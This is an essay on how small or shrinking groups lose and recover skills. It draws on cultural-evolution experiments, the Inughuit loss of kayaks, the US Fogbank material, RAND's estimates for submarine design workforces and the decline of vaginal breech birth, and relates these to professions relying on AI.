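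The experiments probably had different results because some made it easier than others to ignore poor work. In the games and the knot-tying, learners could check the scores and study only the best performer. The students with paper planes had to look at every plane. An earlier paper-plane experiment by Caldwell and Millen, in which learners also had to look at all the planes, found no benefit from larger groups either. Fay and colleagues offer the memory explanation tentatively, and note that learners in larger groups also built planes with more folds, which may have been harder to copy. But their result agrees with one point in the criticism by Vaesen and colleagues, that a larger group helps only under some ways of learning.

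A trainee in a profession of thousands can use reputation, published results and colleagues' recommendations to choose a few people to watch, and a large profession can offer better people to choose from. If those signals disappear, the profession's size may be of little use to the trainee.

### Being connected, but not too closely

Who shares with whom can matter as much as the number of people. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had 300 students play a 45-minute computer game in which they combined simple materials into tools and used the tools to build a virtual totem pole. Some played alone, and others could see their group's discoveries. In one version, six players played in partly connected subgroups. In another, players could see what the others had made but not how they made it.

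| Players | Built a totem pole | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 181 |
| Groups of three | 70% | 774 |
| Groups of six, who saw only the finished items | 65% | 654 |
| Groups of six, who also saw how to make them | 87% | 1,461 |
| Six players in partly connected subgroups | 100% | 1,275 |

The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250. Nobody in a group of three beat that score, but 70% of players in fully connected groups of six and 90% of those in partly connected groups of six at least equalled it. The two kinds of six-player group did not differ significantly in average score. Derex and Boyd think the partly connected players did so well because each subgroup explored its own ideas before sharing them, while fully connected groups tend to rush to follow the first success.

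The game tested how people build up knowledge, not how they lose it, so it provides little evidence about the critical size for keeping a skill. Its most relevant result for work with AI may be that players who saw only finished items did less than half as well as players who also saw the method, and none of them beat the best person who had played alone. A junior who receives a finished answer from AI, without seeing how an expert would have reached it, may be in a similar position.

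A field study by Adrian Bell comes closer to a real craft. He estimated α and β, as Henrich had hoped someone would, from the results of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the weavers' skills followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed, and that the estimates suggested the skill could plausibly decline if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after contact with Europeans, and weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. The study supports the model's account of learning, but it does not show that a shortage of weavers caused the original loss.

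### Do larger societies have more complex tools?

Surveys of past societies cover real crafts over long periods, but they can only show whether population and tools are correlated. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, with more parts in each. An earlier survey of 20 hunter-gatherer groups around the world, led by Mark Collard, found no such link. Those groups' toolkits varied with temperature and the amount of plant growth, which the researchers used as indicators of the risk of running out of food.

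Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then surveyed 40 groups of farmers and herders. This time, population size alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts, and the link remained after they allowed for rainfall and temperature.

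Vaesen and colleagues counted eight surveys that had compared population with at least one other possible cause. Two supported the population effect and six did not. Henrich and colleagues objected to the count because several of the six used the same or very similar data and one contained no test. They also thought Vaesen and colleagues should have considered studies of language, such as one that found larger Polynesian populations gained words faster and lost them more slowly.

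Henrich and colleagues' most damaging criticism concerns the population figures. The model is about the effective population, but the hunter-gatherer surveys used counts of local groups that traded and married across wide areas. One survey of western North America treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for yearly rituals. The counts are also doubtful. For 15 Californian peoples, they compared the figures behind most of the negative results with a more careful set of estimates, and the two sets agreed for only one. One people numbered 360 in the first source and 3,900 in the second. With errors that large, a survey could easily miss a real effect.

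Collard and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their survey of farmers used the same kind of rough count and still found an effect, so they doubted that contact between groups could explain the difference. Henrich and colleagues replied that the farmers belonged to much larger and more distinct peoples, such as the Vietnamese, or lived on islands, so a head count came closer to the number who shared knowledge. Collard and colleagues suggested instead that population might begin to matter only above about 12,000 people, roughly the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier survey. Henrich's model doesn't predict such a threshold, because halving a group has the same harmful effect at any size.

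Specialization could also explain the supportive results. A larger society can sustain people who spend all their time on one craft, and their extra practice may lead to more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive surveys allowed for this. The omission matters when applying the surveys to surgeons or engineers, who are small groups of specialists within very large societies.

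A small number of specialists can become highly skilled, but they are also easier to lose. Henrich and colleagues cite the archaeologist Valentine Roux's study of potters in the ancient Levant. In the fifth millennium BCE and again in the third, a few potters used a wheel to finish pots built from coils of clay. They worked only for the elite, and the technique disappeared when upheavals overtook their patrons, although it was more efficient than the common method of shaping pots by hand. It lasted only after many more potters had taken it up. The craft could vanish without potters becoming less skilled with each generation, because there were too few of them, with too few customers, to survive one crisis.

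### The kayaks of north-west Greenland

The Inughuit of north-west Greenland, the most northerly Indigenous people in the world, are the best-known example of a small group that lost valuable techniques and later regained them. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) reports that they had already lost kayaks and bows when Europeans first reached them in 1818. The historian Kenn Harper, in *Taissumani, July 10*, adds larger boats, bird spears and leisters (pronged fishing spears) to the list. Without boats, the Inughuit had to spend the summer on land and live on food they had stored in spring, and without bows they could not hunt caribou.

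A popular explanation is that an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make these things. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give this explanation in *The Cultural Niche* (2011), but they date the epidemic to the 1820s, which is too late to explain a loss that had happened by 1818. An earlier epidemic could have caused the loss, and disease did kill much of the population of other small Arctic communities, but no one has shown that this happened here.

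Other researchers point to the Little Ice Age, a cold period that lasted several centuries, when wood for boats and bows became harder to find. More sea ice would also have left less open water for kayaks, so people may have chosen to stop making them. Scarce wood cannot be the whole explanation, because Arctic hunters could make bows from other materials. Harper writes that the reasons are not known, and the evidence supports no firmer conclusion.

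The loss may also have come later than popular accounts suggest. In 1921 the explorer Lauge Koch found a kayak at Morris Bay, north of where the Inughuit lived. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, radiocarbon-dated pieces of caribou antler from the kayak and found them surprisingly recent. They argue that people in the region had their own tradition of kayaking and kept it up until shortly before the colonial period. Explorersweb's *An Inuit Shaman and a Great Migration* instead describes the Inughuit forgetting their techniques "over the centuries", until only about 140 people remained and one bad hunting season could have wiped them out.

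If they are right, the Inughuit lost the skill of kayak-making late and fairly quickly, not over many centuries. That fits the death of a few experts, or a decision to stop when conditions changed, better than it fits the gradual decline in Henrich's model. In a fuller study, *The Morris Bay Kayak* (2016), Walls and colleagues still call the loss "apparent" and describe the role of kayak hunting in Inughuit history as poorly understood.

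Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, brought the techniques back in the 1860s. Their leader was a shaman named Qillarsuaq, also spelled Qitdlarssuaq. British naval records help confirm part of the story. Captain Edward Inglefield met him on Devon Island in 1853 with a group of 25 people, and another officer, Francis McClintock, met him five years later. According to Harper, Qillarsuaq probably set out for Greenland in 1859 with 50 to 60 people, at least 24 of whom later turned back. The others reached the Inughuit and reintroduced the kayak, the bow and the fish spear.

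Much of the rest comes from oral history. The Canadian Encyclopedia says that accounts of the journey contain inconsistencies and errors, which make it hard to separate fact from fiction. In Inuit legend, Qillarsuaq learned of the Inughuit on spirit flights, but Harper thinks it more likely that he heard of them from Inglefield and his Greenlandic interpreter. There is much better evidence that the techniques were missing and that migrants brought them back than there is for why they disappeared or how close the Inughuit came to dying out.

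The migrants could make and use kayaks, so the Inughuit could learn from them instead of reinventing the craft. A group that would need many generations to regain a skill on its own can get better teachers at once from people who never lost it. The number of practitioners still matters where learners can recognise the better ones and reach them. A small group with outside contacts may be safer than a larger one without any, but contact helps only while someone elsewhere still has the skill. If hospitals or firms in every country hand the same work to AI at about the same time, there may be no outside experts left to teach the skill again.

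## Fogbank: a nuclear weapons material the United States forgot how to make

The Inughuit relearned how to make kayaks from people who still made them, but when the US government set out in 2000 to make Fogbank again, almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, and a government plant had made it in the 1980s. The country still had its weapons laboratories, a large budget and some of the old paperwork, but it took until 2008 to make the material properly again.

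### Why production stopped

The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, reports that Y-12 closed the production building after it finished the last W76 in 1989. The government dates the decision to the early 1990s. Y-12 later dismantled the production facilities except for a pilot plant, which could make small amounts for tests.

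Closing the plant was a reasonable decision at the time. The Cold War was over, and the United States had usually replaced old warheads with new designs, so it had little reason to keep the ability to remake an old material. But the country stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, which suspended work on untested designs, and in 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to make existing warheads last another 20 to 30 years. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the programme, began work on the W76 in 2000. By then it had few records of how Y-12 had made Fogbank and almost none of the people who had made it.

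When Fogbank production stopped, nobody new learned to make it, so the skill lasted only as long as the former workers remained available. Henrich's model describes a different kind of loss, in which each generation learns the skill a little less well than the last.

### A known risk

When the W76 programme began, the NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks and planned three precautions: building a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practising in the pilot plant in the meantime, and considering a substitute material. According to GAO, it carried out none of the three properly.

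The agency thought two years would be enough to test and perfect the process, so it planned to open the new plant in March 2005. The plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the site lacked recent experience of managing construction as well as of making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Officials also argued with the contractor over which safety rules applied, and told it late in the project to follow stricter ones. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because a separate office managed the construction.

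Work in the pilot plant lasted from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because the NNSA had moved its funding to other warheads. When funding returned in 2004, the staff learned by making the material that certain techniques had a large effect on its quality. With more time in the pilot plant, they might have learned more before full production began.

The NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000. The Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and computer simulations could not yet show that the substitute would work exactly the same way. The NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its review of an earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead found that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong. This mistake is easy to make because an organisation keeps its name and its record of success when its staff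 leave.

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It began an emergency effort called Code Blue, which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants, and it started work on the substitute after all. Code Blue missed its deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

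GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, which counts the $23 million twice. The $69 million was only about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost, but it excludes what the agency had already planned to spend on relearning the process.

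### The impurity nobody had written about

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for designing the warhead's nuclear parts, published its own account in 2009, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to TWZ, most of the people from the original production were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from historical records. The material they made was purer than the original but did not work as it should, because the original had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential.

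The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered. Some of it remained after purification, and a later step depended on it. Nobody tested for it or tried to control it, so the records contained no instruction to keep it. The new process removed more of it, which anyone reading the records would have considered an improvement.

Suppose a bakery's bread rises well partly because of minerals in the local water, but the recipe just lists water. A second bakery follows the recipe exactly, using filtered water, and its bread comes out worse. The first bakers cannot explain why, because they never knew the minerals helped.

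The old workers did not know the missing fact about Fogbank, even as a feel for the work, so it was not tacit knowledge in the usual sense. Interviews before they retired would have preserved much of what they did know, such as which steps were delicate and what a bad batch looked like, but not this fact. Continuous production might have kept the impurity in the process without anyone understanding it, as long as the ingredients and equipment stayed the same. A change in either could have caused the same failure, but experienced staff would have been there to notice that the product had changed and look for the cause.

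The old records held a clue, since the original scientists had noted production failures similar to the new team's. After tracing the problem to the impurity, the new team worked out how much of it the material needed, added that amount in a separate step and checked for it. The United States now makes Fogbank and understands the process better than it did in the 1980s.

Better archives can prevent some of this loss. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a research centre that asks scientists to hand in their papers, and its two largest classified search engines hold tens of thousands of documents that researchers have submitted. The laboratory warns that people do not always hand in important information, which may be lost when they retire. Such an archive would have helped the NNSA in 2000, when it had few records to work from. It would not have revealed the impurity, because people could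 not have filed what they did not know.

### Did the agency really forget?

The NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgot how to make it, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency blames its trouble on the decision to dismantle the plant, and says it then met the difficulties anyone would expect when starting complex production from scratch. It concedes that the retirement of experienced staff made the task harder.

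The denial is right in a narrow sense, since enough of the recipe survived for a new team to rebuild the process. But in March 2007 nobody at the NNSA could follow that recipe and get the right result. GAO wrote that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", and the title of Los Alamos's own article also describes the knowledge as lost.

Bad management may have caused more of the trouble than lost skill did, but losing the skill made the NNSA vulnerable to those mistakes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, read GAO's report as evidence that poor planning and incompetence mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. GAO's findings give good grounds for that reading. The delay in opening the new plant matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly, and the NNSA might have avoided the extra cost by following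 its own plan. But with experienced staff and a working plant, the NNSA would not have needed that plan, and a year's delay in a building project would not have stopped production of the material.

*Curating the Stockpile*, by NukeWatch, a watchdog group that favours disarmament, says people used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. It counters that the Los Alamos article shows the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. The recovery does weaken the case that refurbishment could not work, but "some emphasis" understates the new plant, emergency programme and eight years it took.

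The problem extended beyond Fogbank. In 2020 a GAO director told Congress that future weapons would need explosives that the NNSA had not made at scale since 1993, and cited Fogbank as an example of what could go wrong.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

With Fogbank, the United States lost a manufacturing skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could also be lost if designers trained no successors. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of that work, sets out the evidence.

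They begin with how badly the first physicists misjudged the difficulty of building the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos during the Second World War because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reason that if written information were enough, copying the American atomic bomb should have been much quicker than developing it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also tried to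 copy the bomb, but it took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which took a massive effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of the four years went into producing material and how much into relearning design skills. Britain had people with first-hand experience as well as documents, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet it was still slower. Perhaps a few experts could not carry the skills of several thousand people, or perhaps Britain lacked money and factories more than know-how.

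Later programmes also seem to have needed less than the first. Newer nuclear states could sometimes buy equipment that the pioneers had to make, and South Africa managed with a relatively small, secret programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, but they reply that Iraq, one of the most successful buyers, still needed time to learn to run its equipment and had not solved all its problems when it was defeated in the Gulf War. Their claim holds up better for the major powers' sophisticated weapons than for the crudest ones, which matter a great deal to anyone who hopes that disarmament would be permanent.

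Designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore, its sister laboratory, were emphatic in interviews that computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement, which counts against another objection, that computers can take the place of experience. By the mid-1990s, the laboratories' design programs had up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling fast. Experts have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, so the interviews need support from events.

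According to GAO's report, simulations that were too weak to assess a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 were good enough by 2007 for the NNSA to develop one with more confidence. Better computing had made the country less dependent on a skill it had lost. But when the NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, it assumed that modelling would produce a sound design and that physical tests would simply confirm it. Not all the tests succeeded. Outside reviewers recommended a delay and more tests, but the NNSA went ahead with production. The Air Force officer assigned to oversee the work lacked the technical expertise to warn of the problems in time.

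Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi on the weakness of written records, but it is poor evidence that anyone could uninvent a whole weapon. The United States went without usable new Fogbank for between 15 and 20 years, but many skilled people were still working in neighbouring fields, and the country managed to make the material again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of unmaking a weapons complex. The materials, the institutions and the meaning that people attach to the weapons would also have to go. The United States still had nearly all of these.

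### Why this skill came back

The NNSA had money, surviving records, a pilot plant and perhaps a few former staff. Its engineers also had a clear standard for success, so they could tell by testing that a batch was bad even before they knew why, and could keep changing the process until one passed. They could compare the new material with the original, which was still in old warheads.

A small craft would lack the money, and a medical specialty might have plenty of money but no equivalent of the test. Stored scans with known outcomes can show whether a new doctor reads an image correctly, but no stored sample can show whether a surgeon would have been wise not to operate, or whether a tax adviser would notice what an answer left out. If only people with the skill can tell good work from bad, a team trying to recover it may settle for something worse without realising.

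The country could also wait, because the existing warheads stayed in service and the Navy replaced ageing parts in them until the refurbished ones arrived. The NNSA no longer manufactured one material needed for the B61, so it took that material from bombs it was dismantling. Stocks of finished goods can cover a gap in a manufacturing skill for years. Nobody can store surgery or legal advice this way, and hospital patients cannot wait eight years for treatment.

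Finally, Fogbank was a single material. Code Blue drew on several laboratories and plants whose own skills were intact, and private companies also helped the NNSA. If many professions had let their unaided skills lapse at about the same time, they would all need help at once, and fewer others would be able to provide it.

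## Submarine designers: an attempt to calculate the smallest workforce that keeps a skill

The US government stopped making Fogbank without working out how many people it would need to start again, but the US Navy asked for a similar calculation before an expected gap in submarine design. The resulting report, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), by the American research institute RAND, estimated how many designers and engineers a shipyard should keep while it has no new submarine to design. RAND had already examined the same problem for Britain's Ministry of Defence in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005).

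### Gaps between submarines

For about fifty years, American shipyards always had another nuclear submarine to design when they finished one. But in the mid-2000s, design work on the Virginia class of attack submarines was winding down, and the Navy did not plan to start the next design until about 2014. Only two shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News, did this work. Their designers could spend some of the gap on aircraft carriers and other surface ships, but the yards named 14 specialties, such as silencing and pressure hull design, that work on those ships uses much less or not at all.

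Britain had already been through such a gap. The first boat of a new class had usually come eight to ten years after the first boat of the previous one. Because each class took 10 to 15 years to design and build, the projects overlapped and designers moved from one to the next. But RAND counted 16 years between the first Vanguard-class boat and the expected completion of the first Astute. Many designers moved to other work, and electrical and mechanical engineers had little trouble finding jobs outside shipbuilding. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in a remote part of north-west England, struggled to replace them.

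According to the encyclopedia entry *Astute-class submarine*, by August 2002 the Astute programme was more than three years late and hundreds of millions of pounds over budget. In December 2003 the ministry agreed to add £430 million, and the builder, BAE Systems, took on £250 million of the overrun. Builders had started work before the designers had finished enough of the details, and at one point they had to stop and wait for drawings. Engineers from Electric Boat helped finish them, so Britain, like the Inughuit, got help from people who had kept up the skill.

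The gap was probably one cause among several. The ministry had also handed responsibility for design to private industry and let its own design staff disperse, and the shipyard's management changed often. In 2005 RAND thought it would be difficult to separate the gap's effect from the rest. *Learning from Experience*, a later review of the programme by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, concluded that the ministry and the companies had greatly underestimated the gap's effect and had underestimated what shifting responsibility to industry would mean. Astute is therefore good evidence that a gap can do harm, but it can't show how much of the delay a larger design staff would have prevented.

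### How RAND calculated the number

Electric Boat had listed 639 technical skills that its staff needed to design a submarine. RAND combined that list with Newport News's classification into 16 broad categories, such as acoustics and structural engineering, and asked both shipyards for the ages and experience of the people in each category. Nearly 40% of the skills took at least five years to develop, and two took at least ten years on top of a doctorate. In some categories, many of the people who could teach would soon retire. About half of the planning and production engineers at Newport News were over 50.

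RAND then simulated each workforce in three-month steps. In each step some people retire or leave, and the yard hires or lays off others to match the work available. When a new design begins, three things slow the rebuilding:

- A yard can add only a limited share of its existing staff each year.
- Newcomers work more slowly than experts. In a simplified version of the model, they start at half the speed of an experienced designer and take eight years to reach full speed.
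- Experts can train only so many people at once. If each can take three trainees, two experts can bring on six, and if the yard has hired 15, the other nine must wait.

The simplified version shows how these limits combine in a ten-year project that needs 100 people at its peak. If the yard has kept 50 people employed through the gap, the project finishes on time but costs 9% more than it would with all 100. With 25 people, it costs 15% more and takes 20% longer. With ten, it costs 20% more and takes 70% longer. RAND limited hiring to 25% a year in this example. If the yard could hire much faster, most of the delay would disappear.

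For the real yards, RAND compared the cost of paying designers through the gap with the cost of letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. It assumed the next submarine would take 15 years and 35 million hours of work to design, about as much as the Virginia class.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
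| Cost of the gap and the new design together | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design if the yard cuts staff to match its work | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping them | 10% | 36% |
| Delay if the yard cuts staff | about 3 years | about 7 years |

These are alternatives, because RAND assumed that one yard would do the whole design. According to a summary of the study, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), the 800 and 1,050 include people who would have had work anyway. The numbers also depend on assumptions about hiring, resignations and productivity. Electric Boat would need to keep 650 people under more optimistic assumptions and 1,000 under more pessimistic ones.

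The savings depend heavily on how much delay adds to the cost. RAND assumed that each 1% of delay adds 1%, based on four earlier submarine programmes. In two of them cost and schedule had grown by about the same percentage, and in the other two, including Astute, cost had grown faster. But delay may not have caused all of the extra cost, because a design that proves harder than expected will be both late and expensive even if the lateness itself costs little. By a rough calculation from RAND's rounded figures, without the penalty for delay, cutting staff at Electric Boat would lead to a total of about $3.3 billion, less than the $3.5 billion it would cost to keep them. The main reason to keep a core of designers there is therefore to have the submarine on time. At Newport News, keeping them would still be cheaper, but by well under 10%.

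RAND found that it would be even cheaper to start the next design in 2009 and spread the same work over 20 years. The designers would have real work almost throughout, and the total cost would be 17% lower at Electric Boat and 22% lower at Newport News than with the best 15-year plan. The risk was that parts of the design would be out of date before the first boat went to sea. RAND recommended that the Navy seriously consider this plan, partly because RAND doubted that upgrading old designs, or working on designs that nobody would build, could keep people as skilled as real design work would.

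RAND estimated that Britain would need a much smaller core of about 200 people, costing perhaps £15 million a year. A new submarine would need about 750 designers and engineers at the busiest point, but many could come from other shipbuilding work. The core would consist of people with skills specific to submarines, from a handful in some specialties to about two dozen in marine engineering. RAND based its estimates on interviews and records of earlier programmes, so the figure of 200 is more an informed judgement than a simulation result. It also can't be compared directly with the American figures, because American submarine designs typically took two to three times as many people.

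### A worked example

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the core matters so much. Suppose a profession needs 800 practitioners and has only a core of C experts left. Each expert can train m newcomers at a time, and training takes t years, after which the newcomers can work alone and train others. If nobody leaves, the number of practitioners after k rounds of training is

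C × (1 + m)^k

and the rebuilding takes k × t years. If each expert trains one newcomer at a time (m = 1) and training takes five years (t = 5), the number of practitioners doubles every five years:

| Core at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 800 | | |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | |
| 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Each halving of the core, from 200 experts to 100 and then to 50, adds five years to the time needed to rebuild a full workforce. If training took ten years, each halving would add ten. Rebuilding is faster if each expert can teach more people at once, but a smaller core still takes longer. With three trainees each, 200 experts would produce a full workforce in five years, and 100 would need ten.

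If a fifth of the practitioners also retire or resign during each five-year round, the original core of 200 will grow to only 648 after ten years, and the profession will need a third round. If experts leave faster than they can train successors, the workforce never recovers, however large the core is.

As long as experts train successors faster than they leave, the calculation gives no minimum workforce until someone sets a deadline for rebuilding. A profession that must be back at full strength in ten years needs a core of 200, but one that can wait 15 years needs only 100. Even a single expert could restore the whole workforce in 50 years, if every trainee succeeded and went on to teach. RAND's model has no minimum either, because in it a yard can always rebuild, however few designers it has left. Keeping 800 people at Electric Boat is the cheapest option, but the skill would not necessarily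 be lost with 700 or even 100. The model also leaves out some effects that could make recovery harder, such as good people leaving, or never applying, because the industry seems to have no future.

The core includes only people who can still do the work. Both American yards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency at designing new ones, so RAND did not count them as mentors, even though they had similar skills and still worked at the yards. A profession that uses AI would likewise need to count only people who can still work unaided and have time to teach.

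### Two different thresholds

RAND estimated how many people a yard needs to rebuild its workforce cheaply and on time. Henrich's critical population size, N*, is instead the number below which average skill falls from one generation to the next. In RAND's model, an expert can train only a limited number of newcomers, but every newcomer who stays eventually becomes fully productive, whereas Henrich assumed that one master can teach any number of learners but few of them become as good.

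A group can therefore be large enough to rebuild a workforce in time but too small to maintain the quality of its work, or the reverse. In the worked example, a core of 200 grows to 800 practitioners in ten years, which may be soon enough. But if N* for their skill is about 1,000, the quality of their work would slowly decline over later generations unless they could also learn from people elsewhere. Conversely, 83 learners might be enough to maintain the quality of a skill that is easy to copy, but 83 people would take far too long to train a workforce of 800 if the work were urgent. An organisation that wants to keep a skill should consider both numbers. RAND's is easier to estimate because employers already record ages, resignations and training times.

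### How the estimates have held up

The savings RAND predicted for the United States are difficult to check. They depend on what the next submarine would cost under two different ways of managing the yards' designers, and the Navy could choose only one.

British experience since 2005 broadly supports RAND's warning about gaps. RAND had suggested that designers would have steady work after Astute if they started designing a successor to the Vanguard class in about 2008. But in 2010 the government delayed that successor, the Dreadnought class, by five years. Navy Lookout's *Getting boats to sea* calls this decision and the earlier lack of orders after Vanguard the two biggest errors in the history of the British programme. It says the lack of orders led many designers and builders to leave, which eventually delayed Astute by almost a decade.

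Barrow is still having trouble building submarines. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK nuclear submarines failing* quotes a critic who points out that the sixth Astute-class boat took more than 13 years to build, longer than any earlier Royal Navy submarine. It also reports that Lord Case, who chairs Team Barrow, told members of parliament that delivering a next-generation attack submarine every 18 months would be "a very demanding target".

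Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that the British industry lost knowledge and skills in the quarter-century before 2026, which made its programmes slower and more expensive. The losses affected manufacturing and commissioning as well as design, so Barrow's delays cannot show whether 200 designers would have been enough.

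## Vaginal breech birth: a skill that faded when a safer alternative took over

Britain lost submarine designers because for years they had too little to design. Obstetricians and midwives had a better reason to largely stop attending vaginal breech births, since a large trial in 2000 found that caesarean section was safer for the baby. Hospitals and firms may often adopt AI for similar reasons, after a study finds that it does a job better. Breech birth is a useful precedent because the change was sensible, yet some patients still needed a skill that fewer and fewer staff had.

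A baby is breech when its buttocks or feet, instead of its head, point down the birth canal. Most babies who lie this way in mid-pregnancy turn on their own. *Procedural Optimisation and Unmeasured Implementation in External Cephalic Version at Term* cites a Finnish study of 737,788 births, in which 23.5% of babies born at 24 to 27 weeks were breech but only 2.5% of those born at term. Most other estimates for term births are 3% to 5%. A doctor or midwife can try to turn the baby by pressing on the mother's abdomen. If that fails, she can have a planned caesarean or a vaginal birth.

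In a vaginal breech birth the head comes out last, and pressure on the umbilical cord can cut off the baby's oxygen before it can breathe. *The feasibility of team care for women* (Walker, Spillane and colleagues, 2023) describes how a British project called OptiBreech trains staff to encourage the mother to move and push, to use their hands if that is not enough, and to aim to have the head out within five minutes of the pelvis emerging. About one birth in five needed no help. In another birth, the attendant freed the legs after a minute, waited three more minutes for the arms, and began to help with the head only at five minutes. Delivering the head took another four minutes, and the baby needed neonatal care. A guideline can set the time limits, but the attendant still has to judge whether a birth is progressing or stuck.

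### The Term Breech Trial

Hannah and colleagues (2000), in *Planned caesarean section versus planned vaginal birth for breech presentation at term*, randomly assigned 2,088 women at 121 centres in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth with an experienced clinician. Only 57% of the women in the planned vaginal birth group gave birth vaginally. In the caesarean group, 1.6% of babies died or became seriously ill, compared with 5.0% in the vaginal birth group. The mothers' rates of serious complications in the first six weeks did not differ significantly between the groups.

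According to a summary by Althaus for the Guttmacher Institute, the researchers estimated that every 14 additional caesareans would save one baby from death or serious illness. The number was as low as seven in countries where few babies die around birth, and as high as 39 where many do.

Critics questioned how well the trial represented good care during vaginal breech births. *Is Vaginal Breech Delivery Still a Safe Option?* summarises an analysis by Glezerman, who found that some centres had included babies who were too large or whose heads were tilted back, and that standards of care varied widely. A less skilled obstetrician had also attended more than 20% of the planned vaginal births. If these criticisms are right, the trial's results partly reflected how scarce the skill already was. But a hospital choosing a policy still has to consider the staff it has, and the trial's mix of attendants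 may have been realistic for many hospitals.

The long-term results were also less clear. *Outcomes of children at 2 years after planned cesarean birth* (2004) followed 923 of the children and found that 3.1% of the caesarean group and 2.8% of the vaginal group had died or had delayed development. Many of the babies who were ill at birth had presumably recovered. But only 27 children had either outcome, so the study could have missed a difference of about two percentage points in either direction.

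Vaginal breech births had better results in hospitals with strict rules than in the trial. PREMODA, an observational study of 8,105 women, found no significant difference between the two plans where hospitals selected women carefully and monitored labour closely. According to *Vaginal breech delivery*, a Norwegian expert group found that serious illness was less common among babies born vaginally in Norway than in either group of the trial, perhaps because of close monitoring, national procedures and sufficient skill.

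Skill and careful selection probably remove much of the extra risk, but not all of it. Walker, Spillane and colleagues cite estimates from Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists that about 2 babies in 1,000 die in vaginal breech births with skilled attendants, 1 in 1,000 in head-first births and 0.5 in 1,000 in planned caesareans. *Procedural Optimisation* also reports that planned caesarean is still safer for the baby in recent pooled studies, though more mothers have severe complications.

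### Two months in the Netherlands

Dutch obstetricians delivered about half of term breech babies by caesarean before the trial and 80% within two months of its publication. Molkenboer, Bouckaert and Roumen (2003), in *Recent trends in breech delivery in the Netherlands*, note that the rate was already rising, and give scientific, legal, psychological and emotional reasons why obstetricians were willing to change. Other countries also acted quickly. *Consensus based recommendations for the care of women* (2024) cites a survey in which 92.5% of maternity services across 23 countries had changed their practice.

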